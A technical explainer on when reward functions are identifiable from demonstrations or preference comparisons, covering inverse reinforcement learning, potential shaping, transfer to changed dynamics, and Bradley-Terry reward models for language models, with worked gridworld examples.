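# Reward functions that agree on training data but diverge elsewhere: the identifiability of objectives

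## What does it mean for data to identify a reward function?

A reward function assigns a number to each step an agent takes, and the agent's task is to make the total large. Engineers use reward functions to specify what a machine should do, and economists use much the same object, called utility, to explain what people do. Writing a good reward function by hand is hard for most real tasks, so researchers often infer one from demonstrations of the task, people's choices between pairs of outcomes, or a rough reward that a designer has tried out in a few test environments. Usually more than one reward function fits the data, and these can lead to different behaviour in situations the data don't cover. Identifiability is the question of when only one reward function fits the data.

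*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to keep off the grass where it can. Every yard she has in mind contains only dirt, grass and the target. Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that two reward functions both give +10 for stepping onto the target, −1 for dirt and −3 for grass, but one gives 0 for lava and the other gives −100. In a yard without lava, they assign the same total to every route, so nothing that happens there can distinguish them. If lava lies between the robot and the target, a robot maximising the first reward goes straight across, while one maximising the second goes round. In the paper's story, Alice writes down a reward that ignores lava, though she would have wanted one that penalises it.

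### The vocabulary of sequential decisions

Most of this literature uses Markov decision processes, which have a set of states (for the robot, the squares of the yard) and a set of actions (moves in four directions). The dynamics, written τ, give the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. For example, a robot whose wheels slip might have a 90% chance of moving north when it tries to, and a 10% chance of staying put. The states, actions and dynamics together make up the environment. The reward R(s, a, s′) can depend on the state s, the action a and the next state s′.

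A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The return G of a path is the first reward, plus γ times the second, plus γ² times the third, and so on. A policy π specifies which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. The value V(s) of a policy is its expected return starting from state s. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return.

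Suppose the robot can reach the target over four squares of dirt or two squares of grass, and γ is 0.9. The dirt route has a return of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.73 + 6.56, or about 3.1, and the grass route has a return of −3 − 2.7 + 8.1 = 2.4. Both of the rewards above therefore make the dirt route optimal. A third route, over a single square of lava, would have a return of 9 under the reward that ignores lava and −91 under the reward that penalises it. If the lava-penalising reward is the true one, a robot that optimises the other reward takes the lava route and loses about 94 compared with taking the dirt. The robot's regret is this loss in true return relative to the best available policy.

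### What unlimited data would settle

A reward function is identifiable from some kind of data if unlimited data of that kind, together with stated assumptions about how the data arise, leave exactly one candidate. It is partially identifiable if they rule out some candidates but leave more than one. The candidates that remain form the feasible set.

Imagining unlimited data removes the problem of estimation. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows how this works for demonstrations. (Inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL, means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour.) An observer watches an agent for a very long time and counts how often it takes each action in each state. If the agent keeps returning to every state, these frequencies converge to the agent's policy. Counting which states follow which actions gives the dynamics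 in the same way. The observer then knows the policy and the dynamics exactly, but these still don't determine a unique reward function.

If two rewards give the data the same probability distribution, no algorithm can tell from the data alone which one is true. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) explains that any estimator is a function of the data, so its output has the same distribution whichever reward is true. The same limit applies to Bayesian inference. Each possible dataset is equally likely under both rewards, so even a million observations leave the odds between them unchanged from the prior. A learner may still settle on one of the rewards, possibly the right one, but only because of its prior or some other inductive bias (whatever makes it prefer one hypothesis among those that fit equally well).

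The size of the feasible set also depends on the environment the data come from. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small gridworlds that have the same terrain features in different layouts. Every reward that fits all the optimal demonstrations in the first layout also fits those in the second, but not vice versa. Demonstrations in the first layout therefore yield a reward that works in both, while demonstrations in the second can yield one that fails in the first. The same dependence on layout appeared across 200 randomly drawn layouts. So we can only say whether demonstrations identify a reward for a particular environment.

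### Three ways to learn the wrong reward

Having too little data is the familiar reason for failing to identify a reward function. A robot that has watched a gardener cross the yard only twice may mistake an accident for a preference, but watching more crossings will correct this error.

More data will not correct a wrong model of how the data arise. Any method that infers a reward from behaviour needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how rewards lead to actions. The usual assumption is that people act optimally, or optimally with some noise. Suppose the gardener walks over the grass only because she has never noticed the dirt path behind the shed. A method built on the assumption that she knows the yard and acts optimally will infer that she prefers grass to dirt, and observing more crossings will only strengthen that inference. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse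 Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that the standard behavioural models are robust to some errors of this sort, but that even a mild mistake about the discount rate or the dynamics can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

Ambiguity is the uncertainty about the reward function that remains even with unlimited data and a correct model of behaviour. If a gardener's yard has no lava, a robot cannot learn from her walks what she thinks of lava, even if she is a perfect optimiser and the robot has watched her for years. Only a different kind of data or an added assumption can shrink the feasible set of reward functions.

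In practice the last two problems are hard to separate, because a more realistic behavioural model can add ambiguity. Each human weakness the model allows for is another factor that could explain the same choice. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an extreme example in which people compare pairs of options. Once the model allows for people who pay limited attention and fall back on default answers, any reward can reproduce the observed choice frequencies, given suitable defaults. Without some restriction that distinguishes reward from attention and defaults, neither more comparisons of the same kind nor a larger network will recover the reward.

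This section is about which reward produced the data. What a trained policy ends up pursuing in new situations is a separate question, which can arise even when the reward is known.

### Data sources and the uses of a reward

Whether ambiguity is harmful depends on how the learnt reward will be used. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) turned this observation into a general framework. The framework assumes unlimited data and a correct model of how the data arise, so ambiguity is the only source of error.

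A data source can be treated as a function f that takes a reward function and returns data. For demonstrations, f(R) might be the optimal policy for R in some environment. For comparisons, it might be the ranking of all paths by their return. For noisy data, the output can be a probability distribution. If the true reward is R*, the learner observes f(R*), and a reasonable learner converges to some reward R′ for which f(R′) = f(R*). The data give no basis for choosing among the rewards with this property. The function f sorts all possible reward functions into groups with the same output, and the feasible set is the group that contains R*.

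We can describe these groups by listing the changes to a reward that leave the output of f unchanged. These changes are the invariances of the data source. For instance, doubling every reward never changes which policy is optimal, so doubling is an invariance of optimal demonstrations. The invariances of each common data source have to be proved, and they differ between demonstrations and comparisons.

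The use of the reward gets the same treatment. Let g be the function whose output someone wants to compute from the learnt reward, such as the optimal policy for a particular environment. Learning R′ in place of R* is acceptable if g(R′) = g(R*). The application g therefore tolerates the ambiguity of the data source f when, for every pair of rewards,

f(R1) = f(R2) implies g(R1) = g(R2).

In words: whenever the data cannot separate two rewards, the difference between them has no effect on the result.

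Processing the data therefore cannot restore lost information. A policy computed from a table of Q-values is at least as ambiguous about the reward as the table is. The same object can also appear on either side of the condition. Suppose the data are the full set of optimal policies for an environment, and the use is to find an optimal policy for that same environment. Then f and g are the same function, and the condition holds however large the feasible set is. Skalse and colleagues find that most common data sources meet the condition for this use as long as the environment stays fixed, although noiseless comparisons may not. So the fact that infinitely many rewards fit the data is not enough reason to worry.

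The answer changes when g refers to a different environment, and this can happen even without an unusual hazard like lava. For example, suppose a dark room has a lamp and a button. In each episode, a person either presses the button or waits, and then the episode ends. In the training room, pressing always turns the lamp on and waiting never does. One candidate reward function gives 1 for pressing the button, and the other gives 1 if the lamp comes on.

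| What happens | Possible in the training room? | Reward for pressing | Reward for light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press, lamp comes on | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Wait, lamp stays off | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Press, lamp stays off | No | 1 | 0 |
| Wait, lamp comes on | No | 0 | 1 |

The rewards agree on both things that can happen in the room, so they agree on every possible demonstration there, every comparison between episodes, and even the exact numerical score of each episode. This ambiguity does not matter for finding the best policy in that room, since pressing is optimal under both rewards. Suppose an electrician then rewires the room so that a timer turns the lamp on unless someone presses the button. Pressing is still optimal under one reward, but waiting is now optimal under the other, even though the states and actions are the same as in training and only the dynamics have changed.

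Requiring the reward to depend only on the state and action removes the ambiguity by assumption. Skalse and Abate point out that a reward can always be averaged over the possible next states without changing the value of any policy, but that the averaged reward is equivalent to the original only for one particular τ. In the training room, both candidates average to 1 for pressing and 0 for waiting. In the rewired room, that average is the same as the reward for pressing, so the restriction settles a question that the data left open. Such a restriction is sometimes justified, but the justification has to come from knowledge of the person or the task.

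A third use, learning what a person actually cares about, is more demanding than finding policies. Here g returns the reward itself, so any ambiguity is too much. Skalse and Abate distinguish IRL as a tool for imitation, where a wrong reward is fine if it helps to copy the behaviour, from IRL as a way of learning a person's preferences, where the aim is to find the reward itself.

### Where the problem first appeared

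The question first arose in control theory, where Kalman in 1964 posed what he called the inverse problem of optimal control theory, which is to find all the performance indices for which a given control law (in present terms, a policy) is optimal. His wording allowed for more than one such index. He gave a complete analysis for linear systems with quadratic losses and a single control variable.

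Economists took up related questions in the 1970s, when they tried to recover preferences from observed choices. Cao and colleagues trace this work through Thomas Sargent's 1978 study of the demand for labour and connect it with Robert Lucas's 1976 critique of economic forecasting. Lucas argued that people's decision rules shift when government policy shifts, so a model fitted to behaviour under the old policy will give misleading forecasts under the new one. As in the example of the rewired room, a forecaster who wants to predict behaviour after the change needs the rewards people really face, and a reward that merely reproduces their past behaviour may not be enough.

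Economists built dynamic discrete choice models for this purpose. In these models, a person repeatedly chooses among a few options while considering the future, and random shocks that the economist cannot see affect each choice. Machine-learning researchers later developed a version of IRL in which the agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. Kang proves that the two models imply the same choice probabilities when their scales are suitably matched, so no record of states and actions could show which explanation of the randomness is true. Both fields therefore ran into the same obstacle. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) attributes it to the fact that choices depend only on how the options in a given state compare with one another, so raising the value of every option equally does not change behaviour. Thierry Magnac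 and David Thesmar had proved the corresponding result for the economists' model in 2002.

In AI, the problem goes back to Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Cao and colleagues credit him with recognising even then that the problem has no unique solution. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and called the size of this set "degeneracy". The simplest example is a reward that is zero everywhere, which fits any demonstration because every policy is optimal under it. To get a usable answer, they added a heuristic that picks a reward from the set that separates the observed policy as far as possible from the alternatives.

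## Which rewards explain the same demonstrations, and when does the difference matter?

If the goal is only to copy a person's behaviour, behavioural cloning is easier than IRL. It fits a policy to the recorded states and actions by supervised learning, without inferring what the person was trying to achieve. The main argument for IRL, given by Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is that a cloned policy depends on the dynamics of its training environment, while a reward can in principle carry over to dynamics absent from the demonstrations.

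Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning they know of, which inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. The reward had 360 million parameters, and the routes computed from it were 16–24% better. But if a bridge closes, the recommendations depend on what the reward implies for trips that nobody took, and rewards that fit the old trips equally well may differ on those.

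Suppose a world has two states, x and y. In each, the agent can stay or go to the other state. The discount rate is 0.9, and the true reward f is 1 for going from x and 0 for everything else. The best policy is then to go every time, which yields a reward of 1 on every second step and a return from x of 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26.

### What a perfect demonstrator gives away

An observer watches a perfect optimiser in this two-state world and sees it go at every step, forever. A constant reward explains this behaviour, as it would explain any other. Cao and colleagues mention another trivial explanation, a reward that is positive for the action the demonstrator takes in each state and zero for every other action. Here, that reward gives 1 for going from either state.

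Skalse and colleagues rule out the constant reward by adding the assumption that the demonstrator takes every optimal action at least sometimes, so an action that never appears must be worse than those that do. This is a strong assumption about people, who may always take the same one of two equally good routes. Skalse and colleagues argue that violating it does little harm if the aim is to compute a policy, because the learner might reject an equally good action but will not promote a bad one.

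Even with that assumption, a great many rewards remain. A reward R fits if and only if there is some function Ψ, with one number for each state, such that

E[R(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a is one of the demonstrator's optimal actions in s. (E is the average over next states.) Ψ is the value function under the new reward. The condition doubles as a recipe: pick any Ψ, pick any positive shortfall for each action the demonstrator avoids, and read off a reward that fits.

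For the two-state world, the condition reduces to two inequalities. The reward for staying in x must be less than (reward for going from x + 0.9 × reward for going from y)/1.9, and the reward for staying in y must be less than the same expression with x and y swapped. In other words, staying must give less reward per step than the average of going back and forth, with the first step weighted slightly more. Even unlimited perfect demonstrations establish nothing else about the four unknown rewards. A reward of 1,000 for going and 999 for staying satisfies both inequalities, and so does a reward of 1,000 for going and −1,000,000 for staying.

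The observer knows even less if the demonstrator never enters some of the states. If we add a third state z, the agent can reach it by jumping from x and can never leave. The demonstrator doesn't jump. One explanation is that z has a very low reward. Another is that every step in z gives a reward of 100 but the jump itself gives −900. Being in z is then worth 1,000, which discounts to 900 one step earlier, so jumping is worth 0 in total and going is still better. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, the reward in states a perfect demonstrator never visits can be almost anything, provided that the rewards for actions leading there compensate, so that none of those actions becomes optimal.

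### Why mistakes are informative

People are not perfect optimisers, and most modern IRL methods assume a particular kind of noise. In the entropy-regularised model, the agent receives its reward plus a bonus, at each step, of λ times the entropy of its choice (a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over the actions). Its best policy is then

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ),

where Q and V include the bonuses to come. Every action has some chance of being taken, and better actions have a higher chance. As λ grows the choices approach a coin toss, and as λ shrinks to zero the agent becomes a perfect optimiser. A close relative, the Boltzmann-rational agent, uses the same formula but calculates its Q-values as if it would act perfectly from the next step on.

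With λ = 1, an entropy-regularised agent with reward f goes from x about 63% of the time and from y about 61% of the time. The logarithm of 63/37 is about 0.54, which equals how much better going from x is than staying there, counting all future rewards and bonuses. A perfect demonstrator would go every time however large or small this advantage was, so its size can't be recovered from that demonstrator's record.

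This information depends on the noise having this form and on the observer knowing λ. Doubling both the reward and λ leaves the policy unchanged, so an observer who doesn't know λ can't recover the reward's scale. If the demonstrator has unknown biases, the observer can't infer values from choice frequencies. The observer may also need an impractical amount of data. If one action is better than another by 20, an agent with λ = 1 takes the worse one about twice in a billion choices.

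Still, suppose that the observer knows λ, the dynamics and the policy exactly. Cao and colleagues worked out which rewards are left. For any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and for any function v that assigns a number to each state, the reward

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ τ(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

summed over next states s′, makes π the optimal entropy-regularised policy and v its value function. These are the only rewards that do so.

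Half of the proof shows that every reward that explains the policy has the form above. Taking logarithms in the formula for the policy gives λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Since Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, solving for the reward gives that form with v = V.

The other half is to check that any v works, meaning that when f is computed from v, the agent's actual value function V equals v. If V were higher than v in some states, there would be a state where the excess is largest. The excess there would come entirely from next states, discounted by γ, and no next state would have a larger excess. The largest excess would therefore be at most γ times itself, which is impossible for a positive number when γ is below 1. The same argument rules out a shortfall, so V equals v.

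Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk unknown values. The policy gives k − 1 independent numbers per state, because the probabilities sum to 1, for a total of n(k − 1). That leaves n values free, one for each state, and these are the values of v. In the two-state world, the reward has four unknowns. The two observed frequencies determine two of them, and more demonstrations in that world would not determine the other two.

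Kang explains that we can't tell from the demonstrations how much of an action's appeal is immediate reward and how much is expected future reward. The entropy bonus doesn't resolve this. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) notes that regularisation makes the policy unique for a given reward, but different rewards can still produce the same policy. The ambiguity isn't specific to small finite tables either. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the identifiability results to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones.

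Setting v = 0 gives the reward λ log π(a | s), which Rawat and Rust call a trivial estimator because it fits any observed behaviour perfectly. The formula then no longer depends on the dynamics, so an agent that maximises this reward follows the same policy in every environment with those states and actions, whatever the actions do there. A learner that settles on this reward has done behavioural cloning indirectly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a precise version of this: when the candidate rewards are the scaled logarithms of some class of policies, a standard IRL objective and maximum-likelihood cloning over that class are equivalent optimisation problems. Cao and colleagues find a related assumption in maximum-entropy IRL, a popular family of methods. These methods in effect treat the value function as constant, which amounts to assuming that the demonstrator is short-sighted.

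### Changes that leave the behaviour alone

The free function v is closely related to potential shaping, which engineers use to speed up learning by adding hints to a reward without changing which policy is best. Potential shaping uses a function Φ that gives each state a number, and adds Φ(s) − γΦ(s′) to the reward for moving from s to s′. (Some papers reverse the sign of Φ.) Along any path, the amount subtracted for entering a state cancels, after discounting, against the amount added for leaving it one step later. Only Φ of the starting state is left, and the agent can't control where it starts.

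In the two-state world, setting Φ(x) = 0 and Φ(y) = 10 gives a new reward, f′. Under f′, going from x to y earns 1 + 0 − 0.9 × 10 = −8, going from y to x earns 0 + 10 − 0 = 10, and staying in y earns 10 − 9 = 1.

| Reward | Stay in x | Go from x | Stay in y | Go from y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| f′ | 0 | −8 | 1 | 10 |

Someone with reward f likes leaving x, while someone with reward f′ dislikes it but does it to reach y, where leaving gives a reward of 10. Both should always go. The return from always going is 5.26 starting from x under both rewards. Starting from y, it is 4.74 under f and 14.74 under f′, a difference of Φ(y). The advantage of going over staying is the same in each state under f and f′, so the two people would choose each action with the same probability even if their choices were noisy.

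Shaping is one of two basic ways to change a reward without affecting a noisily rational demonstrator. Skalse and colleagues introduced the other, redistribution over next states, which applies when the reward depends on where an action leads. A redistribution is any change that preserves the expected reward of each action in each state under the given dynamics. It can raise the reward for one outcome and lower it for another by amounts that balance in expectation, and it can change the reward for a transition that never happens by any amount.

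With these pieces their results for demonstrations fit in a small table.

| What the observer knows exactly | What can change in the reward without a trace |
|---|---|
| The Q-values of a policy | Redistribution over next states |
| The policy of a Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised agent | Redistribution and potential shaping |
| The paths such an agent takes | The same, plus any change to transitions it can never reach |
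| All the optimal actions in every state | Anything that keeps exactly those actions optimal |
| The paths of a perfect optimiser that uses all its optimal actions | Anything that keeps those actions optimal in the states it visits |

The first row matters even though demonstrators don't provide Q-values, because a policy is derived from Q-values. Redistribution leaves the Q-values unchanged, so it can't be detected from the policy either.

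Redistribution and shaping cause no trouble while the environment stays the same, because both keep the optimal actions optimal. A learner can even do better than the demonstrator by optimizing an inferred reward. The noisy agent in the two-state world misses 37% of its chances to leave x, and a cloned policy would do the same, but every reward that explains this agent makes leaving optimal every time.

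### When going stops working

Now suppose that something breaks, and an agent that chooses to go from x ends up in x again. Under f, it should keep trying, because each attempt gives a reward of 1, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Under f′, it should stay, because each attempt gives a reward of −8 and no longer leads to the state that made this loss worthwhile. A robot that learnt f′ from a demonstrator whose true reward was f would stay in x and receive nothing, with a regret of 10. If the rewards were the other way round, the robot would keep choosing to go and receive −8 per step, for a discounted total of −80.

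The noisy version of the example (again with λ = 1) gives a third prediction, from the reward with v = 0.

| Reward | Chance of going from x before the fault | Chance after the fault |
|---|---|---|
| f | 63% | 73% |
| f′ | 63% | 0.03% |
| λ log π | 63% | 63% |

All three rewards fit the original behaviour perfectly in both states, even with unlimited data. Under one, the person will go more often after the fault; under another, they will almost stop; and under the third, they will carry on out of habit. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) raised this as a practical problem for IRL. Methods at the time struggled to tell the true reward from one shaped by the training dynamics, and a shaped reward may stop producing optimal behaviour when the dynamics change.

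This does not contradict the 1999 proof by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment. Although f′ came from f by potential shaping, the shaping term in their version depends on the state where the agent actually lands. In that version, the shaped reward for going from x is −8 if the agent lands in y, but 1 if it lands back in x, because the shaping term is then Φ(x) − 0.9Φ(x) = 0. An agent with that reward would keep going after the fault, as it should.

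The reward f′ gives a reward of −8 for going from x, whatever the next state. Because f′ depends only on the state and action, its shaping term is an average over next states under the old dynamics. Equivalently, f′ is a strict shaping of f followed by a redistribution, which changed the reward for going from x and landing in x from 1 to −8. That transition was impossible under the old dynamics, so no demonstration could have revealed the change. Strict shaping is therefore harmless when the dynamics change, as long as the discount rate stays the same. Averaging over next states causes the harm because it ties the reward to one set of dynamics, as in the rewired room.

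Villin and colleagues treat the reward as a point in a many-dimensional space and measure how strongly the demonstrator's policy responds to a small change in each direction. If a change has no effect on the policy, no number of demonstrations can reveal how far the true reward lies in that direction. A learnt reward transfers to new dynamics only if the directions that matter there overlap enough with those the demonstrations revealed. After the fault, the decision in x depends on the difference in immediate reward between going and staying, which is 1 under f and −8 under f′. The original behaviour doesn't constrain this difference at all. Demonstrations under other dynamics can reveal directions that demonstrations in the first environment cannot.

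More demonstrations of the same kind quickly improve the estimate of the reward in the directions that affect behaviour. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, and that in favourable cases no method can do better, up to logarithmic factors. But their error measure weights each direction by how much it affects behaviour. A direction with no effect gets no weight, so this error can fall to zero while the learnt reward remains as far from the true one as f′ is from f.

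Some predictions about new situations are still safe because they are the same for every reward in the feasible set. Rawat and Rust point to work by other economists that shows this for important classes of predictions. For example, suppose the dynamics don't change but someone offers a subsidy for staying in y. Adding the same known amount to f and f′ leaves their difference a pure shaping term, so their optimal policies still agree. Under both, a perfect optimiser starts to stay in y when the subsidy passes about 0.47.

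Economists often want to predict how people would respond to a tax that nobody has tried. Denmark's tax on new cars, for example, has long been among the highest in the world, and there is little past variation to learn from. If a new tax changes only what people pay, the ambiguity in their preferences doesn't affect the forecast. If it also changes what their choices lead to, such as how quickly they can sell a used car, the forecast may depend on which of the rewards that fit the data the economist picked.

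### Almost no constraint under new dynamics

The broken transition is a drastic change, but Skalse and colleagues prove that even a small change in the odds can do significant harm. Suppose that pressing a button leads to one of two outcomes with equal chance, and that waiting is worth 0. Under one reward, both outcomes are worth 1. Under another, the first is worth 11 and the second −9. Pressing is worth 1 on average under both rewards, so it beats waiting by the same margin, and demonstrators with these two rewards behave identically.

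Then the odds shift so that the second outcome occurs 90% of the time. Pressing is still worth 1 under the first reward, but under the second it is worth 0.1 × 11 − 0.9 × 9 = −7, so the agent should wait.

Pressing can have values other than −7 after the shift. For example, outcomes worth −122.75 and 124.75 also average 1 at equal odds, but they make pressing worth 100 after the shift. The general theorem allows this for every action at once. For any true reward, old dynamics and new dynamics, one can choose any expected reward for each state and action where the two dynamics differ. Some redistribution of the true reward then fits the old data perfectly and has exactly those expected rewards under the new dynamics.

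In the proof, the rewards for the possible next states after a given state and action have to satisfy two linear equations, which fix their average under the old probabilities and under the new ones. Two different lists of probabilities that each add up to 1 can't be multiples of one another, so the equations always have a solution.

Redistribution doesn't change Q-values, so the theorem covers any data source that can be computed from them, including all the demonstrators in this literature, perfect or noisy. If the dynamics change in enough places, the data put essentially no constraint on which behaviour is optimal for the learnt reward under the new dynamics. Robots are often trained in simulators whose dynamics differ slightly from those of the real world, and Skalse and colleagues give this as an example of the problem.

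The theorem shows that the feasible set contains a bad reward, but not that a learning algorithm would choose it. It also puts no limit on the size of the rewards, and a small change in the dynamics has a large effect only when the rewards are very large. If the odds move from 50/50 to 49/51, for example, the value of pressing falls from 1 to −7 only if the outcomes are worth 401 and −399. If every outcome is worth between −10 and 10, the same shift changes the value of pressing by at most 0.2. So a robotics engineer has reason to worry when the dynamics change a lot or the rewards have no known bounds, but much less reason with a good simulator and a task with modest stakes.

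Skalse and colleagues state another limit, that the theorem requires rewards that can depend on the next state. If the reward can depend only on the state and the action, there is nothing to redistribute across next states, and a table of Q-values determines the reward completely. Potential shaping is still mostly possible under this restriction, and fully possible when actions have deterministic outcomes. The stay/go example is deterministic, so a reward can fail to transfer even where the theorem doesn't apply.

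The restriction does preserve some information. The reward for going minus the reward for staying is 1 in x and 0 in y under f, and −8 in x and 9 in y under f′. Both pairs sum to 1, as they do for every state–action reward that explains the noisy agent's choices. If going stopped working in both states, the observer could not predict in which state the agent would keep trying to go, but could conclude that it would do so in at least one. If rewards can depend on the next state, the observer cannot conclude even that.

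Restricting rewards to depend on states alone hardly limits an engineer designing a task, who can add a few extra states, such as "has just landed in x", to express what the restriction would otherwise rule out. But an observer's data may not record those extra states, so the observer still needs independent grounds for the restriction.

### Picking one reward from the set

Practical methods have to return an answer, so they include a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the demonstrations. Belomestny and colleagues use a least-squares criterion, which selects a single reward and lets them prove how fast an estimate approaches it. They call this reward a "canonical representative" of the compatible rewards, and the criterion doesn't make it any more likely than the others to be the demonstrator's actual reward.

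Economists usually prefer to fix the reward of one action, called the anchor, in each state. In John Rust's study of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, and the cost of replacement is part of the model's specification. Behaviour alone leaves one number per state undetermined, so fixing the anchor's reward in each state is enough to determine the rest.

Researchers disagree about how much this assumes. Kang calls it a normalisation, which fixes the level of the reward without limiting the preferences the model can express. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong anchor still fits the data perfectly, but its predictions for new environments may be wrong.

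The two-state world suggests that Rawat and Rust have the stronger case, at least when the dynamics may change. Suppose the economist assumes that staying is worth 0 in both states. The only reward that satisfies this assumption and fits the noisy agent's choices is f. If the person's true reward is f′, the assumption is off by only 1, because staying in y is actually worth 1. But the resulting estimate for going from x is 1 when the true value is −8. This error is nine times as large because the person could collect that 1 on every future step in y, and the estimate adds the missing value to the reward for going from x. No demonstration in the original environment would reveal the mistake.

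*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduces a method that is meant to separate reward from shaping automatically. It trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's steps from the learner's, and restricts the classifier's score to the form g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s). Ideally, h captures the shaping and g is the reward to keep. The paper reports better results than earlier methods in experiments where the environment changed.

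Kang proves that g matches the true reward, up to a constant, under demanding conditions. The true reward must depend only on the state, and each action must have a deterministic outcome. The possible transitions must reach every state and link the states closely enough, and training must find an exact optimum. If the reward can depend on the action, the whole family of shaped rewards again fits the demonstrations. If outcomes are random, recovering the true reward requires a further condition on the dynamics, which training cannot enforce.

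Unlike an anchor, the assumption that reward depends only on the state is at least one that behaviour can contradict. Someone who cares only about which of two states they are in will move to the better one and stay there. A perfect demonstrator who keeps alternating between x and y, never staying in either, therefore cannot be maximising such a reward, unless both states are worth exactly the same and the alternation reflects no preference.

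## What do preference comparisons leave undetermined?

Many people who couldn't write a good summary can still tell which of two summaries is better. So developers of language models show raters two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model (a network that scores answers) to predict the raters' choices.

The usual assumption about how rewards lead to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(x, y) is the reward for answering prompt x with y, a rater prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability

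1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))).

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, its chance rises to 73%, and if it is higher by 3, its chance rises to 95%.

The formula contains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so adding a constant C(x) to the reward of every answer to prompt x leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The constant can be different for each prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a question about who is president of South Africa, where the preferred answer named Cyril Ramaphosa and the other named Jacob Zuma. The choice is evidence that the first answer has a higher reward than the second, but not that it is better than an answer to some other question. A reward model that gives 7 to the Ramaphosa answer and 3 to a poem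 about autumn may fit the comparisons exactly as well as one that gives them 7 and 300.

Adding a term C(x) that depends only on the prompt to the reward does no harm if the reward model only has to rank answers to one prompt at a time. It also doesn't change the best policy under the usual training objective, which maximises reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. That policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Adding C(x) multiplies all these products by the same factor, which cancels when they are scaled to sum to 1. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, relies on a similar cancellation. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) shows that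 a term depending only on the prompt, which would require a sum over every possible answer, drops out of the preference probability.

The unknown constant in each prompt's scores matters when someone compares scores across prompts. Suppose a company passes a question to a human whenever the best answer scores below zero, or averages the scores by topic to find where its model is weak. The preference comparisons don't constrain which questions get passed on or which topics score lowest. A trained network will still output definite scores, but its inductive bias determines the constants in them.

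### Comparisons of longer behaviour

C(x) is a simple case of potential shaping, which shifts a path's return by an amount that depends only on where the path starts. When a robot or a game-playing agent takes many steps, raters can compare whole paths or short fragments. Skalse and colleagues worked out what each kind of comparison cannot determine about the reward function, even with unlimited data.

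| What the observer knows exactly | What can change in the reward without a trace |
|---|---|
| The return of every complete path | Potential shaping with Φ = 0 at every starting state, and the rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Bradley–Terry choices between fragments of any length | The rewards of impossible transitions |
| Bradley–Terry choices between complete paths | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, and the rewards of unreachable transitions |
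| Error-free choices between fragments | Always the overall scale and the rewards of impossible transitions; in some environments, any change that keeps single-step rewards in the same order and zeros at zero |
| Error-free choices between complete paths | At least the overall scale, potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, and the rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Choices between lotteries over complete paths | The overall scale, potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, and the rewards of unreachable transitions |

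Φ has to be the same at every starting state because these raters also compare paths that start in different states. Raters of language models normally compare only answers to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt would not change their comparisons.

Fragment comparisons are so informative because the theorem allows raters to compare a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is zero. How often they prefer the step then gives its exact reward. It is unclear how a person would interpret being asked whether a clip is better than no clip.

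### Order and size

Like noisy demonstrators, raters who make Bradley–Terry errors reveal more than raters who never make mistakes. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 10 to one person, and 0, 1 and 1.5 to another. If neither makes mistakes, they rank the outcomes identically, and no number of comparisons between those outcomes will tell them apart. Offering them an even gamble between the worst and best outcomes can distinguish them. The gamble is worth 5 to the first person, who should prefer it to the middle outcome, and 0.75 to the second, who should not.

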